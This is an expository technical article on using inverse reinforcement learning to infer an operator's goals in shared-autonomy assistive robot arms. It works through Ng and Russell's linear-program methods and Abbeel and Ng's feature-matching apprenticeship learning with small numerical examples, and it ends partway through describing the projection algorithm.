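# Inverse reinforcement learning for inferring human goals in shared autonomy

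## What shared control is and why it needs to infer goals

In shared autonomy, which older engineering work calls shared control, a person and an automatic controller jointly determine what a device does. A controller that helps someone steer needs an estimate of where that person is heading, and often the only evidence is the steering itself. Inverse reinforcement learning can help with this estimate. It is a set of methods for working backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it, where a reward is a numerical score for how well things are going for whoever is acting.

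A person in a wheelchair wants a cup from a table that also holds a bowl and a plate. A robot arm is mounted on the side of the chair. Its hand can move along three axes and rotate about three, and its gripper can open and close. The joystick has only two axes, so it cannot control all seven motions at once. The operator (the person who shares control of the device) therefore has to switch between modes, each of which connects the stick to a different part of the arm's motion. In *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), pushing the stick up can move the hand forward, move it up, pitch it up or open the gripper, depending on the mode. The arm's controller has the positions of all three objects and could move the hand to any of them unaided, but it lacks information about which one the operator wants.

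Controlling a robot arm by switching between modes is slow. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa had six able-bodied novices use a joystick and a six-axis arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Changing modes took up 17.4% of their time, and they got no quicker at it over half an hour and more than a hundred switches. The sample was small, but three people who use such an arm daily at home also complained about mode switching in interviews. They said they often gave up on tasks like eating and relied on their caregivers instead.

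Some of this is interface design and needs no inference. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed which motions the joystick produces, so that the hand travels where it points. Across three kitchen tasks with 11 non-disabled participants, average completion time fell from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds and mode switches from 11.1 to 7.4, though the operator still had to control all of the motion.

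### Between driving and delegating

Shared autonomy lies between direct control, in which the operator commands every motion, and robot autonomy, in which a robot perceives its surroundings and pursues its objectives without direct guidance from human operators (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) defines it by how control authority is distributed between operator and system. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses the term more broadly, to include a person and a robot who work side by side with separate bodies, as when one wraps boxes and the other stamps them. The term more commonly has a narrower meaning, in which a person with a joystick and an autonomous system both command the same robot arm.

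Even when a system knows which cup the user wants, there are reasons to leave the user some control. Herlant and colleagues distinguish systems that treat the user as an "indicator of goals", who picks from a fixed set and then waits, from systems that treat the user as a "provider of motion". The first kind is easy to operate, but they cite earlier studies in which taking control away from people often made them less satisfied. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) argue that the human should lead because autonomous systems often lack the common sense and understanding of human values needed in unpredictable settings.

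The operator could instead state the goal, by saying "cup" or pressing a button for it. With three well-separated objects this would probably work, but Javdani and colleagues give two reasons why it often does not. First, many goals lie on a continuum, such as where on the table to set something down or how large a bite to cut, and no one can name a point on a continuum precisely. Second, they cite research from 2003 and 2007 suggesting that requiring explicit communication makes collaboration less effective. That research predates modern speech recognition, so the first reason seems stronger.

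Some operators drive with a tongue-operated joystick, head movements or a sip-and-puff tube, and unless they can also speak easily, they have to answer the system's questions with the same limited controls. Goals also change during a task, so a system that asks would have to ask again at every step. In an example from *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an operator who has just grasped a sponge will probably want to clean a plate with it, but could conceivably want to put it in the microwave.

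Some kinds of assistance don't require inferring the operator's goal. A controller can keep the arm away from obstacles or hold the hand to a straight line. Fu and colleagues also describe work that trains a "copilot" to correct raw commands, for instance by nudging them towards what an expert would typically do. These methods improve the execution of a single movement, but they cannot start turning the wrist for a cup handle while the hand is still half a metre away, because that requires inferring that the operator is reaching for the cup.

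### The model underneath: Markov decision processes

Inferring what someone wants from what they do requires a model that links the two. Nearly all work in this field uses the Markov decision process, which models decisions over time using states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state $s$ includes everything that affects what can happen next. In the joystick example, this is the pose of the hand, the opening of the gripper, the current mode and the positions of the cup, bowl and plate. An action $a$ is a push of the stick or a press of the mode button. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A good arm follows commands almost exactly, so one next state has nearly all the probability, though a cup can slip. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state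 and action. The reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, perhaps 10 for the push that brings the hand to the cup and 0 for everything else. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so reaching the cup sooner is worth more.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An operator's policy would specify, for any position of the hand, how likely a push to the right is. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted return, that is, the average total of all future rewards after discounting:

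$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]$$

The action-value fixes the first action and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ denote its values. Robotics papers often minimise costs, which are negative rewards, instead of maximising rewards.

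Suppose the hand moves along a line, one cell per push, and the cup is three cells to the right. The push that reaches the cup earns 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the first push is to the right, the hand can reach the cup on the third push. The reward is then discounted twice, so the action-value of pushing right is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. A first push to the left puts the hand four cells away, which delays the reward to the fifth push and lowers the action-value to $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$. The gap of about 1.5 measures how bad a mistake the left push would be for someone who wants the cup.

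Most uses of this model simplify how the operator makes decisions. When the operator and the robot both drive the arm, the next state depends on both commands, but Javdani and colleagues model the operator as choosing actions as if the robot contributed nothing. This keeps the operator's decision process separate from the robot's and makes the calculation much easier.

### Forward and inverse problems

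The forward problem is to find an optimal policy given the states, actions, transitions, discount factor and reward function. If the process is small and every part of it is known, dynamic programming solves the problem by computing values from later states back to earlier ones. If parts are unknown or the process is too large, reinforcement learning estimates a policy by trial and error.

The inverse problem has the same inputs as the forward problem, except that observed behaviour replaces the reward. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines it as finding the reward function that best explains either a known policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so the definition also needs a criterion for which explanation is best.

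The problem in this form goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell asked what reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching it, and a model of the environment. One motive was that computational models of human and animal behaviour need reward functions, which are hard to write by hand. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

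Inverse reinforcement learning has an older counterpart in engineering called inverse optimal control, which grew from Rudolf Kalman's 1964 study of the conditions under which a given controller is optimal for some cost. According to Adams and colleagues, its early methods aimed for stability more than optimality and used no demonstrations. The engineer supplied a function certifying that the system would settle, treated it as the optimal value function, and derived the cost to match. Around 2012, by their account, researchers began using observed trajectories instead, and the two fields became hard to tell apart.

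"Inverse reinforcement learning" and "inverse optimal control" mean the same thing for the methods that matter to shared autonomy, though the first term is more common in machine learning. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers "inverse optimal control" for the whole subject because reinforcement learning assumes an unknown system, while most inverse methods assume a known one. Arora and Doshi use "inverse optimal control" only for methods that may never recover a reward.

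### Why infer a reward when one could copy the actions?

Copying looks simpler. Record what people do in each state, fit a function from states to actions, and skip the reward.

Bagnell describes a learner that copies steering in a driving video game. After a small error, it drifts from the centre of the road and meets images unlike those in its training data. It then makes more errors and ends up off the road. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, mistakes over $T$ steps can grow with $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. This weakness of naive copying does not prove that inferring rewards is better, because Bagnell also shows a fix that involves no reward. The learner drives while a teacher supplies the correct steering for the situations it gets into. This reduced failures from three or four per lap to nearly none.

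The better argument for learning a reward rather than a policy is that a reward can transfer to a changed environment. If someone moves the cup to the other end of the table, a policy that amounts to "from here, push right" is now wrong. A reward for having the hand at the cup still holds, and solving the forward problem again gives the new motion. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward function intact. This requires the reward to refer to things that survive the move, such as distance to the cup. A reward for reaching a certain spot on the table carries over no better than the policy does.

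An experiment by Herlant and colleagues shows the effect in people, though it was designed for another purpose. Fifteen participants moved a point across a screen to a target, one axis at a time, pressing a key to switch axes. On a map with two routes, nearly everyone took the shorter one, through a tunnel, when switching was instantaneous. When each switch caused a one-second delay, some took the longer route, which needed fewer switches. A policy copied from the first condition would have predicted the wrong route for those people. The assumption that participants wanted to arrive as soon as possible fits both conditions, though imperfectly. On that map they were in the time-optimal mode 73% of the time, compared with more than 90% on the other two maps.

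Results from experiments with learning algorithms are more mixed. Adams and colleagues report comparisons by Bilal Piot and co-workers in which estimating a reward made performance worse when the true reward was complicated and the environment stayed fixed. Inverse methods performed clearly better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed. A kitchen table, where objects move daily, is closer to the changing case.

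Shared autonomy gives a further reason to infer the operator's reward instead of copying their commands. With a joystick, the operator moves two axes at a time and switches modes to reach the others, so copying those commands would reproduce the clumsiness that the assistance is meant to relieve. The controller can move all six axes at once, and given the operator's reward, it can look for the best motion using its own abilities. Javdani and colleagues count it as a key advantage of the approach that the robot can minimise the same cost function that models the operator.

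### Reward, goal and intended policy

Papers in this literature use "intent" loosely. *Motion Polytopes in Virtual Reality for Shared Control in Remote Manipulation Applications* explicitly uses "goals", "targets" and "intentions" interchangeably. This does little harm because the task is to screw in bolts, and the human and the robot both have the list of bolt locations. Elsewhere, it helps to distinguish three things.

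A reward function scores every state and action. It covers the operator's goal, such as the cup, and also how much they mind a tilted cup, a slow approach or an elbow near the face. Infinitely many reward functions are possible, and estimating one usually takes a set of recorded demonstrations.

A goal is one of a set of outcomes the operator may be pursuing, each with its own reward function. Inferring the goal means choosing among a few hypotheses, and a few seconds of joystick movement may provide enough evidence to do so.

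The intended policy is how the operator means to reach the goal. Two people who want the same cup may go for the handle or for the rim. Javdani and colleagues allow for this by giving each goal several targets, such as 16 grasp poses for a single ball in one example. *Intention Recognition With ProbLog* similarly distinguishes recognising an agent's goal from recognising its plan, the sequence of actions that will achieve the goal. Unlike a plan, a policy also covers what the operator would do after a slip.

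The forward problem connects them. Take each goal $g$ with its reward function $R_g$, solve for the action-values $Q_g$, and derive a policy $\pi_g(a \mid s)$ that favours actions with higher values. Each goal on the list then comes with a prediction about the joystick. In the line of cells from before, add a plate five cells to the right and a bowl three to the left:

| If the operator wants | Value of a push right | Value of a push left |
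|---|---|---|
| the cup (3 cells right) | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| the plate (5 cells right) | 6.56 | 5.31 |
| the bowl (3 cells left) | 6.56 | 8.10 |

A push to the right makes the bowl a less likely goal but does little to distinguish the cup from the plate. The controller can use a series of such pushes to build up a belief, meaning a probability for each goal.

The system needs its rewards before the user starts operating the robot, and its goal estimate can only be as good as those rewards. They can be written by hand. Javdani and colleagues used a cost that is constant far from a target and falls linearly close to it, because they had observed that people move fast at first and then slow down to align the gripper. They call it "by no means the best cost function". Inverse reinforcement learning offers an alternative to this kind of guesswork by learning the rewards from demonstrations.

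Goal inference can also fail because the list of possible goals is incomplete. If the operator wants the spoon but the list holds only the cup, the bowl and the plate, the system cannot infer the right goal from the operator's steering. To address this, Fu and colleagues use a large language model to propose new goals as the scene changes, and their system returns full control to the operator when the joystick movements fit none of the goals.

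## Finding a reward that makes observed behaviour optimal

The earliest algorithms for learning a reward from behaviour require the person's behaviour to be optimal under the learned reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe every reward that meets this requirement, then choose one by a rule of their own. The choice of rule matters a lot because the requirement alone excludes very few rewards.

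### When is a policy optimal?

If the reward in a Markov decision process with $N$ states depends only on the state, the reward function is a vector $R$ of $N$ numbers. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $N \times N$ matrix whose row $i$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $i$. Action labels are arbitrary, so we can use $a_1$ in each state for whatever the person does there, and treat the person as taking $a_1$ in every state.

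The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$, with $I$ as the identity matrix, gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ has the highest action-value in every state. An action-value in state $s$ is $R(s)$, which is the same for every action, plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Only the next state makes a difference, so the test becomes $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ for every other action $a$, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives as a chain of equivalences. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

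$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1$$

The inequality is easiest to read from right to left. $R$ holds the unknown rewards. The inverse matrix $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$ equals the sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ when the person starts in state $i$ and always takes $a_1$. Multiplying this matrix by $R$ gives the long-run value of each state. The difference $P_{a_1} - P_a$ is the change in the probability of each next state when the person chooses $a_1$ over $a$ for one step. The whole product therefore gives, for each state, how much higher the expected value of the next state is after $a_1$ than after a single deviation to $a$, and none of these numbers may be negative. Checking single deviations is enough because a policy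 in a Markov decision process is optimal if no one-step change can improve it.

With $N$ states and $k$ actions there are $N(k-1)$ inequalities, or 75 for a grid of 25 cells and four directions. Each is linear in $R$, so the problem is easy to solve.

### Zero and constant rewards always qualify

If every reward is zero, the left side of the condition is zero and the inequality holds. The same is true if every state has the same reward $c$, because every state then has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$ and no action is better than another. Someone who is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, so indifference can explain any behaviour. Researchers call this problem degeneracy.

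Requiring strict inequality, so that $a_1$ is the only optimal action, excludes constant rewards. But Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, because any reward that passes the strict test also passes when multiplied by a small positive number. Fixing the scale doesn't solve the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out zero but still allows a reward that is equal everywhere. Many informative rewards also make the observed behaviour optimal.

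### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell narrow the choice with two preferences. The first is for rewards that make deviating from the person's policy costly. In each state, they take the action-value of $a_1$ minus that of the next-best action, and add up these margins over all states:

$$\sum_{s} \left( Q^{\pi}(s, a_1) - \max_{a \neq a_1} Q^{\pi}(s, a) \right)$$

In the earlier line of cells, the margin was about 1.5 when the hand was three cells from the cup. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so the sum of the margins has no maximum unless the rewards have a ceiling, $R_{\max}$.

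The second preference is for simple rewards. Ng and Russell subtract $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, where $\lambda$ is a number the designer sets. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the choice of absolute values by their tendency to leave only a few states with a reward other than zero. The full problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \neq a_1} \left\{ \left(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\right)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \right\} - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} |R_i|$$

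subject to the optimality condition and to $|R_i| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. Here $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of the table. The formula leaves out a factor of $\gamma$ from the margins, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$.

This problem has a minimum inside a maximum, and Juneja (2020) wondered in a review how it could be a linear program. The standard reformulation adds a variable $t_i$ for each state, constrains it to be no larger than the margin over each alternative action, and maximises the sum of the $t_i$. At the optimum, each $t_i$ equals the smallest margin for its state. A second variable per state, at least as large as both $R_i$ and $-R_i$, replaces the absolute value. The problem is then linear, so ordinary solvers can handle it.

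The solution changes abruptly with $\lambda$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, 2012) describes a threshold $\lambda_0$ above which the program returns zero everywhere and below which the reward stays well away from zero. This happens because doubling $R$ doubles both the margins and the penalty. If any permitted reward has margins that exceed its penalty, scaling it up improves the objective until some state reaches $R_{\max}$. Otherwise, zero is optimal. The designer's choice of $R_{\max}$ therefore determines the size of the recovered rewards. Fischer recommends a $\lambda$ just below the threshold, where the reward is as simple as it can be without being zero.

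### An example with two states

Let state 1 be "the hand is away from the cup" and state 2 "the hand is at the cup". Action $a_1$ leads to state 2 from either state, and $a_2$ leads to state 1. The person always takes $a_1$, so they go to the cup and stay there. The tables are

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

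Someone who starts at the cup collects $R_2$ forever, so $V_2 = R_2/(1-\gamma)$. Someone who starts away from it collects $R_1$ once and $R_2$ from then on, so $V_1 = R_1 + \gamma R_2/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting gives $V_2 - V_1 = R_2 - R_1$. The discount factor cancels, and the condition in both states reduces to

$$R_2 \ge R_1$$

This is all that the behaviour implies: being at the cup is at least as good as being away from it.

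The linear program returns something much more specific. The margin is $R_2 - R_1$ in each of the two states, so with rewards between −1 and 1 the program maximises

$$2(R_2 - R_1) - \lambda\left(|R_1| + |R_2|\right)$$

Raising $R_2$ from 0 to 1 adds $2 - \lambda$ to the objective, and so does lowering $R_1$ from 0 to −1. If $\lambda$ is below 2, both changes increase the objective, so the solution is $R_2 = 1$ and $R_1 = -1$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, both changes decrease it, so both rewards are zero. If $\lambda$ is exactly 2, the program has many solutions.

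The −1 on state 1 comes from the heuristic, not the data. A person who likes having the cup and is indifferent to being without it, with $R_2 = 1$ and $R_1 = 0$, would behave identically. That reward is sparser, but the program never selects it when $\lambda$ is below 2, because it scores $2 - \lambda$ and the reward with the −1 scores $4 - 2\lambda$. The preference for simplicity doesn't change the result until $\lambda$ exceeds 2, when the program sets both rewards to zero.

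With only these two states, the invented penalty does no harm, because both rewards lead to the same policy. But the main reason to learn a reward was to reuse it when the surroundings change. Suppose someone takes the cup away, and the arm can now either wait where it is or fold into a rest position with a reward of 0. A controller using $R_1 = -1$ would fold the arm to avoid the penalty for waiting, while one using $R_1 = 0$ would have no reason to move. The person's behaviour provides no evidence for choosing between the two rewards.

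### Large state spaces

A table with one reward per state is impossible when the state is a continuous quantity such as the pose of a hand. Ng and Russell's second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, \phi_i(s)$$

For a robot arm, the features $\phi_i$ might be the distance to the cup, the tilt of the gripper and the distance from the operator's face. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm finds their weights $\alpha_i$, each between −1 and 1. The value function is also linear in the weights. If $V_i^{\pi}$ is the value function of the person's policy when $\phi_i$ alone is the reward, then $V^{\pi} = \alpha_1 V_1^{\pi} + \dots + \alpha_d V_d^{\pi}$. A separate routine computes each $V_i^{\pi}$ once, and the search for weights is again a linear program.

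The optimality condition keeps its meaning: in every state, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high after $a_1$ as after any other action. Two difficulties arise. There are now infinitely many states to check, so the algorithm draws a large finite sample $S_0$ and checks only those. And the features may be too crude to express any reward that makes the policy optimal, apart from zero. Ng and Russell therefore turn the condition from a strict rule into a penalty. They maximise

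$$\sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \neq a_1} p\left( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{sa_1}}[V^{\pi}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{sa}}[V^{\pi}(s')] \right)$$

where $P_{sa}$ is the distribution of next states after action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive or zero and $2x$ when it is negative. A state in which the person's action looks worse than an alternative costs twice as much as an equally large margin elsewhere earns. The factor of 2 is a heuristic choice, according to Fischer. The problem stays linear because $p(x)$ is simply the smaller of $x$ and $2x$.

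### Recorded trajectories

Both algorithms so far need the person's entire policy, that is, what they would do in every state, including states they never visit. In practice, a researcher has only recordings of what the person did. Ng and Russell's third algorithm uses these recordings, along with a simulator that can run any policy and a method for finding an optimal policy for any reward. It does not need the transition tables.

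Instead of comparing actions state by state, this version compares whole policies by their value from a fixed starting state $s_0$. For each feature, it averages the discounted total along the recorded trajectories. These averages, multiplied by the weights, estimate the value of the person's policy, $\hat{V}^{\pi^*}(s_0)$. Simulated runs give the same estimate for any other policy. The algorithm starts with one random policy $\pi_1$ and then repeats two steps:

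1. Solve a linear program for the weights that maximise $\sum_{i=1}^{k} p\left(\hat{V}^{\pi^*}(s_0) - \hat{V}^{\pi_i}(s_0)\right)$, where $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ are the policies collected so far.
2. Solve the forward problem for the resulting reward, and add its optimal policy to the collection.

Each round produces a rival policy that maximises the current reward, and the next linear program has to find weights that give the person's behaviour a higher reward than this rival too. Suppose there are two features, being at the cup and being close to the operator's face, with the following discounted totals.

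| Policy | At the cup | Close to the face |
|---|---|---|
| the operator's recordings | 4.8 | 0 |
| a random policy | 1.0 | 0 |
| the best policy after round one | 5.9 | 1.5 |

In the first round, the operator and the random policy differ only in their time at the cup. The linear program gives the cup a weight of 1, and the weight on closeness to the operator's face makes no difference, so suppose the solver leaves it at 0. The best policy for this reward takes a short cut past the face and reaches the cup sooner, scoring 5.9 to the operator's 4.8. The algorithm can infer a weight for closeness to the face only after it has found a policy that goes near it. The second linear program sets this weight to −1, which lowers the short cut's score to 5.9 − 1.5 = 4.4, below the operator's 4.8.

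The loop has no built-in stopping point and, in Vaidyanath's account, runs until the user is "satisfied". Every round requires solving a complete forward problem, which can take a lot of computation for a real robot. Abbeel and Ng later built their method around the discounted feature totals, requiring a policy to match them.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on simulated agents whose true reward they knew. In the smallest test, the agent started in the lower left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and received a reward of 1 in the upper right corner. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Plots reproduced by The Gradient show that the tabular program, given the optimal policy, recovered simpler rewards as $\lambda$ increased. The programmer Shaz-5 later repeated the test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a close approximation of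 the true reward.

Ng and Russell tested the algorithm with linear features on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. They built the estimated reward from 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of position. Fischer judged the result very close to the true reward, and Shaz-5 also found that it captured the true structure. Ng and Russell also tested a variant with the goal at the bottom of the valley, a reward of 1 inside the goal area and 0 elsewhere, and a discount factor of 0.99.

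The most informative test used recorded trajectories in a continuous version of the grid. The agent moved 0.2 in its chosen direction across a unit square, with random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and received a reward of 1 in one corner region. The features were a 15 × 15 array of bell-shaped bumps, so the algorithm had to find 225 weights. It used 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. According to slides on *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the optimal policy for the fitted reward disagreed with the true optimal policy in 3% to 10% of cases, but did not score significantly worse under the true reward.

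Arora and Doshi argue for judging a learned reward by how much value its policy loses under the true reward. Comparing the rewards directly is misleading, since shifting and rescaling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Counting mismatched actions is also misleading, because a single wrong action can ruin a task while many others do no harm. For example, going up and then right across an open square is often as good as going right first.

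These results show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold exactly. The demonstrators were simulated agents acting optimally, and the features were flexible enough to describe the true reward. The algorithms also received 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps each, or 150,000 actions, which an operator giving one joystick command per second would need almost 42 hours to produce.

In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) takes the goal of learning from a demonstrator to be producing similarly optimal behaviour. The continuous grid was a success by that standard. Shared autonomy requires a higher standard, because its controller moves in ways the operator cannot and so relies on the reward in situations the demonstrations never covered.

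### What the method assumes of the person

The tabular algorithm takes the transition probabilities as given. This is often reasonable for a robot arm that follows commands closely, but elsewhere a researcher has to estimate them, and a reward that fits the estimated probabilities may fail on the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples are enough. With their reformulation of the problem, which also penalises the sum of absolute rewards, this number grows as $n^2 \log(nk)$ for $n$ states and $k$ actions. An arm with seven motions, each divided into ten positions, has ten million states, which makes $n^2$ equal to $10^{14}$, so the guarantee is useful only for small problems.

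The assumption that the person's every action is optimal is harder to satisfy, because people make mistakes. In the two-state example, suppose the person goes to the cup as before but then slips and moves away. Going to the cup is optimal only if $V_2 \ge V_1$, and leaving it is optimal only if $V_1 \ge V_2$. Both are optimal only if $V_1 = V_2$, which requires $R_1 = R_2$. The remaining rewards therefore can't show which state the person prefers, and for any positive $\lambda$ the program returns zero.

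Even if the person stays at the cup 99 times and leaves once, a policy that mixes the two actions is optimal only when they are equally good. The conclusion is therefore again $R_1 = R_2$, however rare the slip is, whereas a human observer would dismiss the one departure as an accident.

The penalty version tolerates violations better in larger problems, where the margins in many states can outweigh a violation in one. It doesn't help in the two-state case, because any margin the reward creates in state 1 comes with an equally large violation in state 2, and the violation has twice the weight.

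With recorded trajectories, a slip lowers the person's average score without making any reward impossible, but the algorithm can still infer the wrong reward from it. For example, the operator in the table reached the cup later than the short cut would have allowed. They may have been keeping the arm away from their face, or they may not have minded it there and simply fumbled a mode switch or found the joystick awkward in that direction. The recordings would be the same, and the algorithm would infer a dislike of having the arm near the face in either case, because it can explain behaviour only through preferences.

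People solve the same task in several ways, and even one person is not always consistent. Martin lists both as practical problems in a university lecture on inverse reinforcement learning. If one person grasps the cup by the handle and another grasps it by the rim, pooling their recordings produces an average that may describe neither person.

According to Vaidyanath, Ng and Russell planned to account for noise in observations and in the choice of actions, and for behaviour that is far from optimal as a whole, they suggested looking for rewards that hold only within particular regions. Researchers are still working on how to learn from imperfect demonstrators, as the title of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* indicates.

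## Apprenticeship learning by matching feature counts

Ng and Russell's algorithms pick one reward out of many that explain a person's behaviour equally well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) instead looked for a policy that earns about as much as the expert does under the expert's own reward, and accepted that they might never learn what that reward is. In this literature, "expert" means whoever gives the demonstrations, skilled or not.

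Abbeel and Ng's motivating example was driving, in which a driver trades off speed, distance to the car in front and choice of lane, among other things. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Listing the things that matter is much easier than weighting them, so they kept Ng and Russell's representation of the reward as a weighted sum of known features. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise this reward but may not succeed.

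### Why equal feature counts mean equal reward

Let $\phi(s)$ be a vector of $k$ features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and let the true reward be $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

As in Ng and Russell's algorithms with features, value is linear in the weights, because the weights are the same at every step:

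$$V(\pi) = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected reward, whatever the weights are.

A near match is nearly as good. If the distance between $\mu(\pi)$ and the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w^*\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second uses Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the length of $w^*$ is at most 1.

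Suppose a road has two lanes, with one feature for each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted time is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The expert changes lanes during each drive, spending 6 units of discounted time in the left lane and 4 in the right, so its feature counts are (6, 4). If the left lane is worth 0.5 per step and the right lane −0.5, the expert earns $3 - 2 = 1$, and so does any other policy with the same feature counts. If the lane values are swapped, they all earn −1.

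### The max-margin and projection algorithms

Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for finding a policy that matches. The max-margin version is close to Ng and Russell's loop for recorded trajectories:

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over the best of the policies collected so far: $t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \min_j w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j)$.
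3. Stop if $t \le \varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add the optimal policy to the collection, and return to step 2.

The limit on the length of $w$ makes step 2 a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem to separate one point from a set of others. Step 3 adds the stopping rule that Ng and Russell's loop lacked.

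On the two-lane road, suppose the first policy always drives on the right and has feature counts (0, 10). The expert's counts differ from these by (6, −6), so the best weights are about (0.71, −0.71), which give the expert a lead of 8.5. The optimal policy for these weights always drives on the left and has counts (10, 0). In the next round, the always-left policy beats the expert under any weights that favour the left lane, and the always-right policy does so under any that favour the right. The expert's largest possible lead over both policies is therefore zero, so the algorithm stops.

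Step 2 has to compare the expert with every earlier policy, not just the latest. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the method as a game between an imitator and a classifier, and warns that the two could cycle if the classifier trains only on the imitator's current strategy. In the two-lane example, weights chosen by comparing the expert with always-left alone would favour the right lane, so the best response would be always-right, and the next weights would favour the left lane again.

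When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection does as well as the expert to within $\varepsilon$, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and choose one, and they show that the designer never needs to inspect more than $k + 1$. Another option is to mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', so a second quadratic program can find the mixture closest to the expert. In this example, that mixture chooses always-left with probability 0.6 and always-right with probability 0.4, which gives $0.6 \times (10, 0) + 0.4 \times (0, 10) = (6, 4)$.

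The projection algorithm needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu_0$, and repeats three steps:

1. Set the weights to $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, and stop if their length is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Find the optimal policy for these weights and its feature expectations $\mu$.
3. Move $\bar\mu$ towards $\mu$, as far as the point on the line that is closest to $\mu_E$. The fraction of the way is $\alpha = (\mu - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E - \bar\mu) \,/\, \|\mu - \bar\mu\|^2$.

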